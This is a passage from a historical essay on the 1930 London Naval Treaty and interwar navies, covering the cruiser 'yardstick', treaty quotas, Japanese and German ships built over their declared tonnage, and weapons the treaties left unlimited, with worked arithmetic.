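In February 1929 Admiral Hilary Jones, who had been a delegate at Geneva, suggested that Britain and the United States could get around the deadlock by agreeing how much a 6-inch cruiser was worth relative to an 8-inch one. Britain could then have more tonnage, the United States could have more 8-inch guns, and both could treat the result as parity. The American diplomat Hugh Gibson presented the idea publicly in April, and it soon became known as the yardstick.

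Henry Stimson, the new secretary of state, set out how it would work in a telegram to London that July, published as the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)*. The standard would be a new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns. Only displacement, age and guns would count, because Stimson thought that protection, speed and living space depended on those three. In its simplest form the formula would be:

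equivalent tons = displacement × age factor × gun factor

Braisted gives the values that Jones proposed. A 6-inch gun was worth 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, because it fired faster and was as effective at normal battle ranges. A twenty-year-old ship was worth 60 per cent of a new one. The navy's General Board said 50 per cent. For a 4,300-ton British light cruiser at the end of its life, that difference matters:

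4,300 × 0.60 × 0.96 = 2,477 equivalent tons

4,300 × 0.50 × 0.96 = 2,064 equivalent tons

The choice of age factor alone changes the total for twenty such ships by about 8,300 tons, most of a treaty cruiser's tonnage. The board correctly objected that the factors were subjective.

Each side also had a reason to rate the other's ships highly. Jones had spent the summer of 1927 insisting on 8-inch guns, but he valued the guns on Britain's small cruisers almost as highly when the question was how much those ships should count against Britain's limit. Ramsay MacDonald, who became British prime minister in 1929 and wanted to hold down the number of large American cruisers, wrote that such ships were "worth almost an infinity of smaller craft". The Americans kept the values they assigned to ships secret from the British throughout the negotiations.

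MacDonald at first pressed for the yardstick, writing in a message preserved by the US State Department that little could be done without it. By September his navy had reduced its demand to fifty cruisers totalling 339,000 tons, fifteen of them with 8-inch guns. He offered the United States eighteen 8-inch-gun cruisers, but the General Board wanted twenty-one. President Herbert Hoover called the board to the White House on 11 September, and after a day of argument it accepted the British total but not the American limit of eighteen. MacDonald worried that if the United States had more of these ships, Japan would ask for more, followed by Australia and New Zealand.

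Hoover and Stimson gradually dropped the yardstick, fearing it would bring the talks back to technical detail. In February 1930 the American and British delegates in London agreed that it was impossible. The next day Stimson's delegation voted to accept eighteen large cruisers. The Spectator's *The Formula of Parity* (1929) had already called this kind of parity a fiction, but one that did not matter as long as countries kept the peace.

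American Foreign Relations, a reference work, treats the episode as a warning that mathematical formulas can hide political problems, but Braisted credits the yardstick with getting the two governments talking again. Both judgements seem fair, since the promise of a formula let each side reopen the question without first making a concession.

One exchange rate did get into the treaty. The United States could give up any of its last three heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each. The figure looks like a measure of fighting power, but simple subtraction produces it:

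British cruiser total: 339,000 tons

American cruiser total: 323,500 tons

10,000 + (339,000 − 323,500) ÷ 3 = 15,167 tons

If the Americans made all three swaps, they would have fifteen heavy cruisers and about 339,000 tons, the same as Britain. The fair exchange for 10,000 tons would have been only about 10,400 tons by Jones's gun factor.

### The terms of 1930

Delegates signed the new treaty on 22 April 1930. Its text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, divides cruisers by their guns. Those with a gun above 6.1 inches became known as heavy cruisers and the rest as light cruisers. By the end of 1936 each navy had to be within these totals, in long tons:

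| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 |

Japan was allowed 69.8 per cent of the American tonnage across these four types, almost the 70 per cent its naval staff wanted. In heavy cruisers it was allowed only 60 per cent. The Americans also agreed not to complete any of their last three heavy cruisers before 1936. The quotas still angered much of the Japanese navy.

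A destroyer could displace up to 1,850 tons and carry 5.1-inch guns, but ships above 1,500 tons could make up no more than 16 per cent of a navy's destroyer tonnage. Submarines could displace up to 2,000 tons and also carry 5.1-inch guns, but each navy could have three of up to 2,800 tons. The parties extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936, though France and Italy could still build the tonnage they had been entitled to begin earlier. The United States, Britain and Japan gave up nine old battleships and battlecruisers in total, but could keep three of them, partly disarmed, for training.

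France and Italy signed the treaty but did not accept its quotas. Italy wanted parity with France, and France, which had coasts on two seas and an empire in Asia, refused. An escalator clause let the other three signatories exceed their quotas if naval building by a country not bound by them threatened their security.

The treaty also filled a gap in the reporting rules by requiring each navy to notify the others within a month of laying down or completing a cruiser, destroyer or submarine. The navy had to give the ship's type, standard displacement, length, beam, draught at that displacement and largest gun calibre. It did not have to report armour, speed or the number of guns, and there was still no right to check the figures.

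### *Mogami* and the large light cruisers

Britain and Japan had already used up their heavy cruiser quotas. Leaving out the old *Hawkins* class, Britain had thirteen 10,000-ton ships built or building, plus *York* and *Exeter*, which made fifteen. In Hansard (1930), the First Lord of the Admiralty told the Commons that three more planned ships would not go ahead. Japan's twelve matched its quota to the ton:

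8 × 10,000 + 4 × 7,100 = 108,400 tons, as declared

Any new cruiser for either navy therefore could carry guns no larger than 6.1 inches. But the treaty allowed a light cruiser to be as big as a heavy one. In February 1930 the British had proposed limiting light cruisers to between 6,000 and 7,000 tons. Stimson refused any limit below 10,000 because the US Navy wanted large hulls whatever guns they carried.

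Japan used this freedom first. Its *Mogami* class, designed in 1930–31, had fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets and a planned speed of 37 knots. According to Navypedia, the navy wanted the magazines protected against 8-inch shells, as on its heavy cruisers, and the engines against 6.1-inch shells. Japan declared the ships at 8,500 tons each, but the design had already reached 9,500 tons in 1931, despite extensive welding to lighten the hull.

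The finished ships were heavier still. Military Wiki gives 11,169 tons on trials. Other published figures put the standard displacement at about 11,000 tons, nearly 30 per cent above the declared weight. That percentage excess is about twice that of Japan's and Italy's earlier overweight cruisers. Because the light cruiser quota limited total tonnage, the false figure also made room for more ships. The four *Mogami*s together exceeded their declared weight by about 10,000 tons, more than the declared weight of a fifth ship.

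The new reports could not reveal this, because even 2,500 extra tons lowered the hull in the water only about as much as a full load of oil would.

Japan had planned from the start to replace the triple turrets quickly with twin 8-inch ones, and began doing so in 1939. NavWeaps lists the class among the ships that later received the navy's newer 8-inch gun. With shell weight rising as the cube of calibre, the change in the weight of one salvo was about:

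(10 × 8³) ÷ (15 × 6.1³) = 1.5

The ten larger guns fired 50% more weight in each salvo, though they fired more slowly. The swap was legal because the treaties had expired by 1939. Planning for it in 1931 was probably legal too, because the treaty classed a cruiser by the guns it carried, but the declared tonnage was false.

American officers were arguing about a large 6-inch cruiser before *Mogami*. In 1928 Rear Admiral Andrew Long wrote that such a ship would have no chance of victory against an 8-inch cruiser of the same size. At the London conference Captain A. H. Van Keuren, a naval constructor, replied that the 8-inch cruiser was "an artificial type" that gave up protection for guns and speed. Captain Harry Yarnell, the navy's head of engineering, proposed a 10,000-ton ship with twelve 6-inch guns. Fanning points out that the two sides often meant different guns. The General Board had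 in mind the old 6-inch gun of the *Omaha*s, while its critics meant a new model that fired faster.

The result was the *Brooklyn* class, begun in 1935, with fifteen of the new guns and a displacement just under 10,000 tons. The size followed from the American case for large hulls, and the number of guns matched *Mogami*'s. The quota explains the number of ships:

143,500 − 70,500 for ten *Omaha*s = 73,000 tons, enough for seven

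The navy built seven, followed by two similar ships.

For Britain the new type was a setback. It had gone to Geneva wanting many small cruisers, and after 1930 it built the 7,000-ton *Leander*s, with eight 6-inch guns, and the *Arethusa*s of just over 5,000 tons, with six. Neither could comfortably face a ship with fifteen. The Admiralty turned to the Town class, begun in 1934, which had twelve 6-inch guns and displaced about 9,100 tons in its first ships. To keep fifty cruisers within the treaty, Britain needed thirty-five light ones averaging:

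192,200 ÷ 35 = 5,490 tons

Each Town used about as much tonnage as one and two-thirds such ships. The first Towns entered service in 1937, after the quotas had lapsed.

### Small ships outside the quotas

The 1930 treaty exempted some small warships from all its totals, since navies needed patrol vessels, minesweepers and colonial gunboats that posed little threat to a fleet. For ships between 600 and 2,000 tons it attached conditions, and the US Navy designed two gunboats, *Erie* and *Charleston*, almost exactly to them:

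| | The exemption | *Erie* |
|---|---|---|
| Standard displacement | Up to 2,000 tons | 2,000 tons |
| Guns | Up to 6.1 inches, with no more than four above 3 inches | Four 6-inch |
| Designed speed | Up to 20 knots | 20 knots |
| Torpedoes | None | None |

*Erie* had the guns of a light cruiser on little more than the tonnage of a large destroyer, but she was too slow to work with a battle fleet or catch most warships. The exemption therefore worked roughly as intended. The Americans got a useful ship for showing the flag in Central America that posed little threat to other navies.

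The exemption for ships of 600 tons or less had no conditions at all. At Geneva, the technical committee had agreed to exempt such ships only if they carried no torpedo tubes and could not exceed 18 knots. Those conditions were missing from the treaty of 1930. Japan, whose naval staff considered its destroyer quota too small, designed the *Chidori* class of torpedo boats to displace 535 tons, with three 5-inch guns, four torpedo tubes and a speed of 30 knots. It planned twenty of them:

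20 × 535 = 10,700 tons

That would have added about 10 per cent to its destroyer tonnage without using any of the quota. France and Italy were not bound by a quota but also built torpedo boats of around 600 tons, so the treaty was probably not the only reason navies built them.

The Japanese navy treated its ordinary destroyers in much the same way. Most new ones had to stay under 1,500 tons, and with the *Hatsuharu* class, begun in 1931, the navy tried to fit nearly the armament of the larger *Fubuki* class into about 1,400 tons. The ships had five 5-inch guns and nine torpedo tubes, with one gun mounting raised above another at the bow.

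### *Ryujo* and the carriers in waiting

Japan laid down the small carrier *Ryujo* in November 1929, planning about 8,000 tons and one hangar so that she would not count toward its carrier quota. Five months later the London treaty redefined a carrier as any ship built exclusively to carry, launch and land aircraft, "whatever its displacement", so *Ryujo* and any successor now counted toward the quota.

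After *Akagi* and *Kaga*, Japan had 27,200 tons left for carriers, and *Ryujo*'s planned tonnage would reduce that to about 19,200. Because *Ryujo* used up part of the quota, she needed to carry more aircraft. The navy added a second hangar above the first, which doubled her capacity to 48 aircraft but put a great deal of weight high on a narrow hull.

With little carrier tonnage left, Japan designed other ships that it could convert into carriers in a war. The treaty exempted auxiliary vessels, such as supply ships and submarine tenders, if they had no armour or torpedoes, could not exceed 20 knots and met limits on guns and aircraft equipment. The submarine tender *Taigei*, begun in 1933, displaced about 10,000 tons, and the navy meant to turn her into a carrier in roughly three months. Four more submarine and seaplane tenders followed, also designed with conversion in mind. All five became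 carriers between 1940 and 1944. *Taigei*'s conversion took nearly a year, partly because her engines needed replacing and an American air raid damaged her in dock.

Japan could carry out this plan without a false declaration like the one it made about *Mogami*'s tonnage. A tender without a flight deck was not a carrier under either treaty's definition. Article XIV of the 1922 treaty barred navies from preparing merchant ships for conversion in peacetime, but neither treaty had a matching rule for a navy's own auxiliaries.

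The Japanese navy paid a large part of the cost of the fast liners *Kashiwara Maru* and *Izumo Maru* and had the builders plan for hangars and aircraft lifts. In 1942 the ships became the carriers *Junyo* and *Hiyo*. Article XIV, had it been in force, would probably have forbidden these plans, because it banned preparations "for the installation of warlike armaments". Japan might have argued that a lift is not an armament, but the rule was clearly meant to prevent merchant ships from being built for conversion into warships.

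Yards laid down both liners in 1939, more than two years after the treaty and its carrier quota had expired, so the quota cannot have been the direct reason for them. Subsidising a liner gave the navy most of a carrier, while a shipping company paid the rest of the cost.

### *Tomozuru* and the Fourth Fleet

On 12 March 1934 the *Chidori*-class boat *Tomozuru*, in service for just over two weeks, capsized in a storm during an exercise off western Japan. About 100 of her crew of 113 died.

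When a ship heels, buoyancy on the lower side pushes her upright again, but the higher her centre of gravity, the weaker that effect becomes. Extra weight raises the centre of gravity by:

added weight × its height above the old centre ÷ new total weight

Adding a 25-ton gun mounting 14 feet above the centre of gravity of a *Chidori*, which weighed 738 tons fully loaded, would raise that centre by 25 × 14 ÷ 763 = 0.46 feet, or five and a half inches. The same mounting would raise a 10,000-ton cruiser's centre of gravity by less than half an inch. A small ship may have only about two feet of margin, and the *Chidori*s carried guns meant for destroyers more than twice their size.

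The navy reviewed the stability of its recent ships, including those still under construction. It rebuilt the *Chidori*s with three lighter 4.7-inch guns and two torpedo tubes instead of four, and added ballast low in the hull. This brought them to 600 tons, the upper limit of the exemption, and slowed them by two knots. It also cancelled the other sixteen boats in favour of the *Otori* class, which displaced 840 tons and therefore counted as destroyers under the treaty. The navy removed a third of the *Hatsuharu*s' torpedo tubes and moved the raised gun to the stern. *Ryujo* returned to the dockyard for a year to have her hull widened and ballasted.

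The second accident, in September 1935, exposed weak hulls. The Fourth Fleet, a temporary force assembled to play the enemy in the annual exercises, ran into a typhoon east of northern Japan. The seas broke the bows off two *Fubuki*-class destroyers, *Hatsuyuki* and *Yugiri*. They also damaged *Ryujo*'s bridge and strained the hulls of several other ships, including *Myoko* and *Mogami*. More than fifty men died.

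A ship in large waves bends like a beam. When a crest is under the middle, the ends droop and the deck stretches. When the crests are at the ends, the middle sags and the bottom stretches. Thinner plates save weight but bear more stress. Early welds could also crack where a riveted joint would have given a little.

The treaties are less to blame for this accident than for the first. *Tomozuru* resulted directly from the 600-ton exemption, but Japan designed the *Fubuki*s in the mid-1920s, when the only treaty limit on a destroyer's tonnage was the general one of 10,000 tons. Their designers had cut hull weight to fit more guns and torpedoes into a fast ship, which suggests that the naval staff's demands would have produced some weak ships even without a treaty. The limits made this problem worse because a designer who needed more strength could not simply ask for a bigger hull.

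Repairs took several years. Yards added plates to the *Fubuki*s and cut down their upper works, which raised their displacement from a declared 1,750 tons to over 2,000. For a time, the navy returned to riveting the most heavily stressed parts of its hulls. *Mogami*'s welds had already cracked when she fired her guns on trials. According to Military Wiki, the yards fitted her and her sisters with bulges to make them steadier, which brought them to 11,200 tons and slowed them by two knots. Japan continued to list the ships at 8,500 tons.

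## Weapons and methods the treaties left free

The naval treaties did not limit how far a torpedo could run, how many aircraft a navy owned or how often its ships practised fighting at night. Costlow argues that limiting one kind of weapon usually moves competition into others, and the cruisers of the 1920s fit that argument well. The argument is harder to test for things the treaties did not limit, because navies would have tried to improve them anyway.

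A treaty limit probably caused a change if the work began after the limit, officers gave the limit as their reason, and forces it did not affect did nothing similar. If the work was already under way, the limit may have sped it up. If unaffected forces were doing the same thing, the timing may be a coincidence. It also matters whether the change redirected money or ingenuity. A government that buys submarines instead of battleships has redirected money, while officers and engineers can turn to a new problem with very little spending.

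### Submarines against the battle fleet

Japan's 1918 war plan was to seize the American base on Luzon in the Philippines, wait for the American fleet to cross the Pacific and destroy it in one great battle. In the 1923 version, large, fast submarines would also attack the fleet repeatedly as it crossed, according to Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy writing in Goldstein and Maurer. Rear-Admiral Suetsugu Nobumasa worked out the method while commanding a submarine squadron from 1923 to 1925.

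The submarines did not have to sink many ships to make up for the treaty ratio. Japan's naval staff wanted 70 per cent of American strength, and the treaty allowed Japan 315,000 tons of capital ships against 525,000:

315,000 ÷ 0.70 = 450,000 tons

525,000 − 450,000 = 75,000 tons, or just over two battleships of the maximum size

The plan came a year after the treaty and directly addressed the problem the ratio had created. But Japan had begun expanding its submarine force before the treaty. Milford, in *Imperial Japanese Navy Torpedoes Part II*, counts only sixteen Japanese submarines completed by the end of 1918, when other major navies had each built 80 to 100. Japan began many more from 1919, including some with larger torpedo tubes in 1920–21. The treaty therefore seems to have changed how Japan planned to use its submarines more than it prompted Japan to build them. Some money also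 shifted to submarines, since the navy's building plans in the mid-1920s heavily emphasized large ones. The 1930 treaty then capped Japan's submarines at 52,700 tons.

Japan's strategy depended on the American fleet coming quickly. Most of the naval staff expected the loss of the Philippines to enrage the American public so much that the fleet would have to sail at once. Other officers asked what would happen if the fleet stayed at home until it was overwhelmingly strong. By Milford's count, Japanese submarines sank an average of about one ship each during the war, mostly merchant vessels, while American, British and German submarines averaged between two and a half and four ships each.

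### Training in the dark

Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief naval expert in Japan's delegation at Washington, had bitterly opposed the ratio, but the navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo (no relation), overruled him. When Kato Kanji took command of the Combined Fleet in December 1926, he ordered relentless night exercises. Darkness favours the side with fewer battleships, because cruisers and destroyers can get close enough to use torpedoes before the battleships' gunners find them.

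The exercises were dangerous. On a moonless night in August 1927, two cruisers collided with two destroyers, causing 120 casualties according to Asada. (Asada describes all four ships as cruisers, but *Warabi* and *Ashi* were destroyers.) Kato told his commanders afterwards that they needed more of these drills, which had taken all the navy's energies "ever since the acceptance of the 10:10:6 ratio".

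Few officers linked their work to the treaty so directly. But Kato hated the treaty and had a strong motive to blame it for his fleet's hardships. The Japanese navy had also used night attacks before the treaty. Its destroyers opened the war with Russia in 1904 with a night torpedo attack on Port Arthur. The treaty probably made the navy train harder at something it already valued. The extra training used fuel, damaged ships and killed sailors, but it did not require a new class of ship.

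### The Type 93 torpedo

Most torpedoes of the 1920s burned their fuel with compressed air. Air is only about 23 per cent oxygen by weight, and nearly all the rest is nitrogen, which does not burn, takes up space and leaves a visible trail of bubbles. Engineers in several navies saw the advantage of pure oxygen, but it can explode on contact with oil. Japan began experimenting with oxygen-enriched air in 1916 and gave up after a few years, apparently because of explosions.

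In 1926 Japan ordered twenty conventional torpedoes from the Whitehead factory at Weymouth and sent eight naval officers to study how the factory made them. The officers concluded, correctly, that the British battleships *Nelson* and *Rodney* carried large torpedoes that used enriched air or oxygen. Their report reached Japan in the summer of 1928 and prompted engineers at the Kure naval arsenal to resume work on oxygen torpedoes by the end of the year.

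The Tides of History (2019), drawing on David Evans and Mark Peattie's history of the Japanese navy, *Kaigun*, describes how Captain Kishimoto's team made oxygen safe enough to use in a torpedo. They machined the oxygen lines to remove tiny pits where oil could collect, and cleaned them thoroughly. The engine started on ordinary air and then switched to oxygen. The navy test-fired the new torpedo in 1933, adopted it as the Type 93 in November 1935 and began issuing it to cruisers in 1938.

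Milford gives it a range of 20,000 metres at 49 knots with a 490-kilogram warhead. The navy's best air-driven torpedo of the same diameter could run 7,000 metres at 46 knots with 400 kilograms. Most of the gain came from leaving out the nitrogen. The Type 93 carried 299 kilograms of oxygen, and to get that much from air it would have needed:

299 ÷ 0.23 = 1,300 kilograms of air, about 1,000 of them nitrogen

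At full range a Type 93 torpedo took about thirteen minutes to reach its target, and a ship moving at 20 knots would travel more than eight kilometres in that time. The Japanese navy therefore planned to fire as many as a hundred at once. It seems to have abandoned these mass attacks by 1943, although that year a single Type 93 fired from 22,000 yards sank the American destroyer *Strong*.

The treaties probably did no more than speed up Japan's development of the Type 93, its pure-oxygen torpedo. Japan's oxygen experiments began six years before the Washington treaty, and the first cruisers to carry its 24-inch torpedoes were laid down in 1920–21. Britain was also working on oxygen-enriched air, even though it had the joint largest battleship allowance. Japan's smaller allowance may help explain why it went on to build a pure-oxygen torpedo and fit it widely to its cruisers and destroyers,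 while Britain stopped short of one. A navy that expected to have fewer battleships had more to gain from a weapon that let a destroyer sink one, but Japan had expected to have fewer before 1922 too.

Very little money had to move to get it started. The twenty Whitehead torpedoes cost 30,000 yen each, and Japan paid another 150,000 yen for instruction in how to design and make them:

20 × 30,000 + 150,000 = 750,000 yen

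That was about 0.15 per cent of the navy's 1921 budget.

### Bombers that needed no carrier

The 1930 treaty left Japan very little spare carrier tonnage, but land-based bombers did not count against it. Yamamoto Isoroku, who had attended the London conference as a naval delegate, took charge of the technical side of naval aviation at the end of that year. He promoted long-range bombers that could fly from Japan's islands and attack an approaching fleet. The first of these flew in 1933, and Mitsubishi's much better Type 96 followed in July 1935. Later versions could fly about 4,400 kilometres. In August 1937 Type 96s crossed the East China Sea from Taiwan and Kyushu to bomb Chinese cities, and in December 1941 they and their successors sank the British capital ships *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* off Malaya.

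The treaty is a more plausible cause of this programme than of the torpedo, because the programme began soon after the quotas and met a need they had increased. But lighter metal airframes and better engines were making long-range bombers possible everywhere. The prototype of the American B-17, designed for an army air force that no naval quota affected, also first flew in July 1935. Japan would very likely have had such aircraft by the late 1930s without the treaty. The quotas help explain why its navy wanted them so early and trained their crews to attack ships.

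### American bases that could move

In 1920, American navy planners wanted to make Guam their main fortified base in the western Pacific, according to William Braisted in Goldstein and Maurer. Article XIX, the 1922 freeze on Pacific bases, ended that plan, so a fleet sent to fight Japan would have to bring its base with it.

In 1922 the planners estimated that supplying the fleet on its way across the Pacific would take 35 per cent of the American merchant marine and every American tanker. They also estimated that a floating dry dock able to lift the largest warships would take eighteen months to build. Such a dock is a hollow steel structure that sinks low enough for a ship to enter, then pumps out water to lift the ship clear. In 1923 the navy added a secret appendix to its readiness plan that listed the docks and other equipment for one main base and a smaller one nearer Japan.

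The American fleet also practised the crossing, as part of the effort to overcome one of the treaty's limits. Its new cruising formation put the supply ships inside rings of battleships, cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and could change direction without breaking up. In 1925 Admiral Robert Coontz took 56 vessels from Hawaii to Australia and New Zealand, roughly as far as from Hawaii to Manila, to show that a fleet could look after itself at that distance. Kato Kanji and his officers saw the cruise as a rehearsal for an attack on Japan, which gave them another reason to work around the treaty's limits on their own navy.

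John Kuehn, a historian of the navy's General Board, argues that the freeze made American officers more inventive. In *Agents of Innovation* (2009), a U.S. Naval Institute interview named after his book, he rejects what he calls the myth that the treaty was uniformly bad for naval design. He says the freeze pushed the navy to create "the blueprint (if not most of the ships and systems)" for a fleet that hardly needed land bases. His evidence includes the General Board's 1922 statement of naval policy, which was explicitly based on the treaty and distributed throughout the fleet. Pearlman (2010), reviewing the book, thinks Kuehn proves "hands down" that the treaty left the navy stronger by 1941.

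The idea of a mobile naval base was much older than the treaty. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Movable Base* (1904) proposed a base of floating docks, repair ships, colliers, ammunition ships and hospital ships. It also discussed passing coal between ships at sea, which still worked badly in rough weather. By 1917 American destroyers were taking on oil under way in the Atlantic. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Preliminary Design Plan for a "Self-Propelled Floating Dry Dock"* (2007) describes a March 1920 proposal for a dock that could cross the ocean under its own power. Navy designers drew one 1,050 feet long with a speed of 10 knots, but the navy did not pursue it.

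The navy might have needed mobile bases even without the freeze. Congress was refusing to pay for many of the ships the treaty allowed, so it might well have refused to fortify Guam. In the Philippines, exercises in 1925 and 1926 showed that long-range guns could wreck the naval facilities in Manila Bay, and by 1928 American planners no longer counted on holding the bay for the fleet. The freeze did turn mobile bases from a marginal idea into a central part of American war plans. Kuehn makes a strong case for that change in priorities, but his case that the freeze produced the equipment is much weaker.

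Naval Historical Center's *Building the Navy's Bases in World War II* shows that the navy was slow to acquire mobile docks. Engineers studied them throughout the 1920s, but the navy got no money for one until 1933, and that dock could lift only 2,200 tons. In 1935 it obtained $10 million for a dock big enough for any warship. In May 1936, Dominion's *American Naval Plans* reported that the navy was ready to start building it for Pearl Harbor. The bids were too high, and the navy abandoned the project when it could not get more money. The large docks that served the fleet in the Pacific were built after the United States entered the war. The biggest could lift 90,000 tons and consisted of ten sections, which crews towed separately and welded together on arrival.

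American planners had found a way to make up for the missing bases within two years of the treaty, but the navy did not get most of what it needed for another twenty years. The General Board was partly to blame, because in 1924, when Coontz was calling a mobile base the fleet's greatest need, it refused to put a dry dock ahead of ships.

The treaty's freeze on Pacific bases made the U.S. Navy's need for longer-ranged ships more urgent. American officers had asked for ships that could cross the Pacific even before the treaty. In 1925 Admiral Edward Eberle, the head of the navy, recommended longer-range submarines, more carrier aviation and 10,000-ton cruisers to make up for the missing bases, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Congress authorised eight of the cruisers but at first funded only two.

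### Aircraft the treaties did not count

The treaties limited the tonnage of aircraft carriers, but a navy could own as many aircraft as it could afford. The number it could take to sea still depended on its ships, so designers looked for ways to carry more. Japan's second hangar on *Ryujo* was one example. The American navy found another in a clause of the 1930 treaty that let a navy fit landing decks to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage without counting those ships as carriers:

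323,500 × 0.25 = about 80,900 tons, enough for eight 10,000-ton cruisers

The navy designed a cruiser with guns forward and a flight deck behind them. Kuehn treats this flying-deck cruiser as an example of how the treaties encouraged invention. The legal reason for the design is clear, but the navy never built one.

The carrier limits also did not reflect how many aircraft each country could produce in a long war. In 1928 American planners estimated that within thirteen months the United States could be making 1,500 aircraft a month, or 18,000 a year, while Japan could make at most 700 a year. At those rates Japan would have built about 4 per cent as many aircraft as the United States, although it was allowed 60 per cent as much carrier tonnage.

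Most of the improvement in aircraft probably just coincided with the treaties, since air forces and airlines everywhere wanted planes that flew faster and further. The treaties also don't easily explain why Japan had much better aerial torpedoes than the United States in 1941, because both countries were equally free to develop them. Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum credits Japan's success to frequent live firing in training, which exposed faults early enough to fix them. American torpedoes usually failed when the United States entered the war.

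### How much money moved

Arms Control Wonk (2012) says the treaty redirected shipbuilding into heavy cruisers and submarines, and calls the pause in battleship building a fiction. Some spending did move, but far less than the treaty stopped. By the end of 1930 the five navies had begun 44 cruisers of the maximum size, nominally about 440,000 tons. The fifteen unfinished American capital ships that Hughes offered to scrap in 1921 would alone have displaced 618,000 tons. Tonnage is a rough guide to cost, but the gap is too large to support the idea that cruisers simply replaced battleships in naval budgets. Japan's naval spending also stayed well below its 1921 level for the rest of the decade.

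The treaty may even have discouraged Britain from building weapons it did not limit. Costlow quotes a study which found that the Admiralty thought it unwise to ask for more carriers or aircraft while politicians were hoping for further cuts. Britain could have built more of both without breaking the treaty.

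## Germany: the 10,000-ton armoured ship and the agreement with Britain

The Washington treaty did not bind Germany, which did not take part in the conference. The Treaty of Versailles governed the German navy, and it limited the number of ships much more strictly but was much vaguer about how to measure their tonnage.

Article 181 of the Treaty of Versailles, printed in the US State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, left Germany six old battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats. Article 191 banned submarines. Under Article 190, Germany could build new ships only to replace battleships and cruisers that were at least twenty years old, or smaller ships that were at least fifteen. A new armoured ship could displace up to 10,000 tons, a light cruiser 6,000, a destroyer 800 and a torpedo boat 200.

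These clauses do not specify whether the 10,000 tons included fuel, ammunition or stores, and the Washington definition of a ton came three years later. They also set no maximum gun calibre for ships. Article 192 let the Allies decide how much armament each ship could carry, and their control commission used its powers to refuse 7.5-inch guns for a class of light cruisers. But the control commissions had left Germany by June 1927, when the navy announced the guns of its first new armoured ship.

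The Allies had expected Germany's 10,000-ton limit to produce a slow, Scandinavian-style coast-defence ship. The Washington Treaty then set the same tonnage limit for cruisers and limited their guns to 8 inches, but Germany could put 11-inch guns on a 10,000-ton ship built as a replacement battleship. In any of the five navies bound by the Washington Treaty, that ship would have counted as a capital ship.

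### *Deutschland*

German designers first sketched two extremes, a 32-knot cruiser with eight 8.1-inch guns and a 22-knot ship with four 15-inch guns. Later sketches had six 12-inch guns, which the navy reduced to 11-inch partly to avoid provoking the Allies. The ship was controversial in Germany too, and the Social Democrats fought the 1928 election on the slogan "Food not Panzerkreuzer" (armoured cruisers). *Deutschland* was laid down in February 1929 and entered service in April 1933, followed by her sisters *Admiral Scheer* and *Admiral Graf Spee*. The German navy called them armoured ships, and the British called them pocket battleships.

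Each of *Deutschland*'s shells weighed 660 pounds. Fired together, her main guns compare with those of the Italian cruiser *Zara* as follows:

*Deutschland*: 6 × 660 = 3,960 pounds

*Zara*: 8 × 276 = 2,208 pounds

The designers paid for the guns mainly with speed. *Deutschland* had 54,000 horsepower for 26 knots. To reach 32 knots, about what a treaty cruiser could make, she would have needed:

54,000 × (32 ÷ 26)³ = about 100,700 horsepower

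The machinery for the extra power would have weighed about 940 tons at 45 pounds per horsepower, the figure used earlier for *Myoko*'s steam machinery. The German ship's armour was also thin, with a belt of only 3.1 inches, compared with 4 inches on *Myoko* and 5.9 on *Zara*.

The builders also saved weight by welding over 90 per cent of the hull, which made it 15 per cent lighter than a riveted one. On a hull of about 3,700 tons, this saved some 650 tons. The ship's diesel engines gave her a range of 10,000 nautical miles at 20 knots, enough to attack merchant ships far from home. She could outgun any cruiser and outrun most battleships, so only the world's few battlecruisers could expect to both catch and beat her.

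Germany declared all three ships at 10,000 tons, but none of them met that figure:

| | Standard displacement (tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| *Deutschland* | 10,600 | 6% |
| *Admiral Scheer* | 11,550 | 16% |
| *Admiral Graf Spee* | 12,340 | 23% |

Because the Treaty of Versailles did not define the ton, Germany could have argued for a measure of displacement that also left out ammunition and stores. That might have brought *Deutschland* close to 10,000 tons, but not *Graf Spee*, which was 2,340 tons over the limit. Germany did not rely on this argument. In January 1936 its naval attaché in London declared *Graf Spee*'s standard displacement to be 10,000 tons, according to Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German pocket battleship Admiral Graf Spee* (2025). The attaché gave her draught as 5 metres, though it was about 5.8 metres at her true standard displacement.

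The gap between the two treaties therefore made *Deutschland*'s guns legal, but her declared weight was false. The name "pocket battleship" also overstated her strength. In December 1939 three British cruisers, only one of which had 8-inch guns, damaged *Graf Spee* off the River Plate in South America. Her captain scuttled her because he believed that stronger British ships were near.

### Germany's offer and France's reply

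When the Allies learned the details of the design, Germany offered to stop building the first ship in return for admission to the Washington system. It asked for 125,000 tons of capital ships, 24 per cent of Britain's allowance and 71 per cent of France's. Britain and the United States were inclined to make concessions, but France refused because admitting Germany would have replaced the naval limits of Versailles. Without a settlement, the Allies had no legal means of stopping a ship that appeared to comply with the peace treaty.

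The offer would have limited Germany to 125,000 tons in 1929, compared with the 183,750 tons Britain agreed to in 1935, but the German government of 1929 could not have guaranteed that Hitler would keep to the lower limit.

France answered with a larger ship. The Washington treaty had allowed it to begin 70,000 tons of new capital ships in 1927 and 1929, but it had built none. In February 1930 a French memorandum said France must use some or all of this tonnage because of "a new type of battleship", which The Spectator (1930) took as a plain reference to the German ship. A November 1932 cable report in Papers Past announced the order for *Dunkerque*, a 26,500-ton ship with eight 13-inch guns. She was the first French capital ship in nearly twenty years, and the report noted that she undermined a British plan to limit new capital ships to 22,000 tons.

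France soon began a second, which brought the total to 53,000 tons. In March 1935 a member of Parliament asked whether a proposed French ship of 35,000 tons would break the treaties:

53,000 + 35,000 = 88,000 tons, against the 70,000 allowed during the pause

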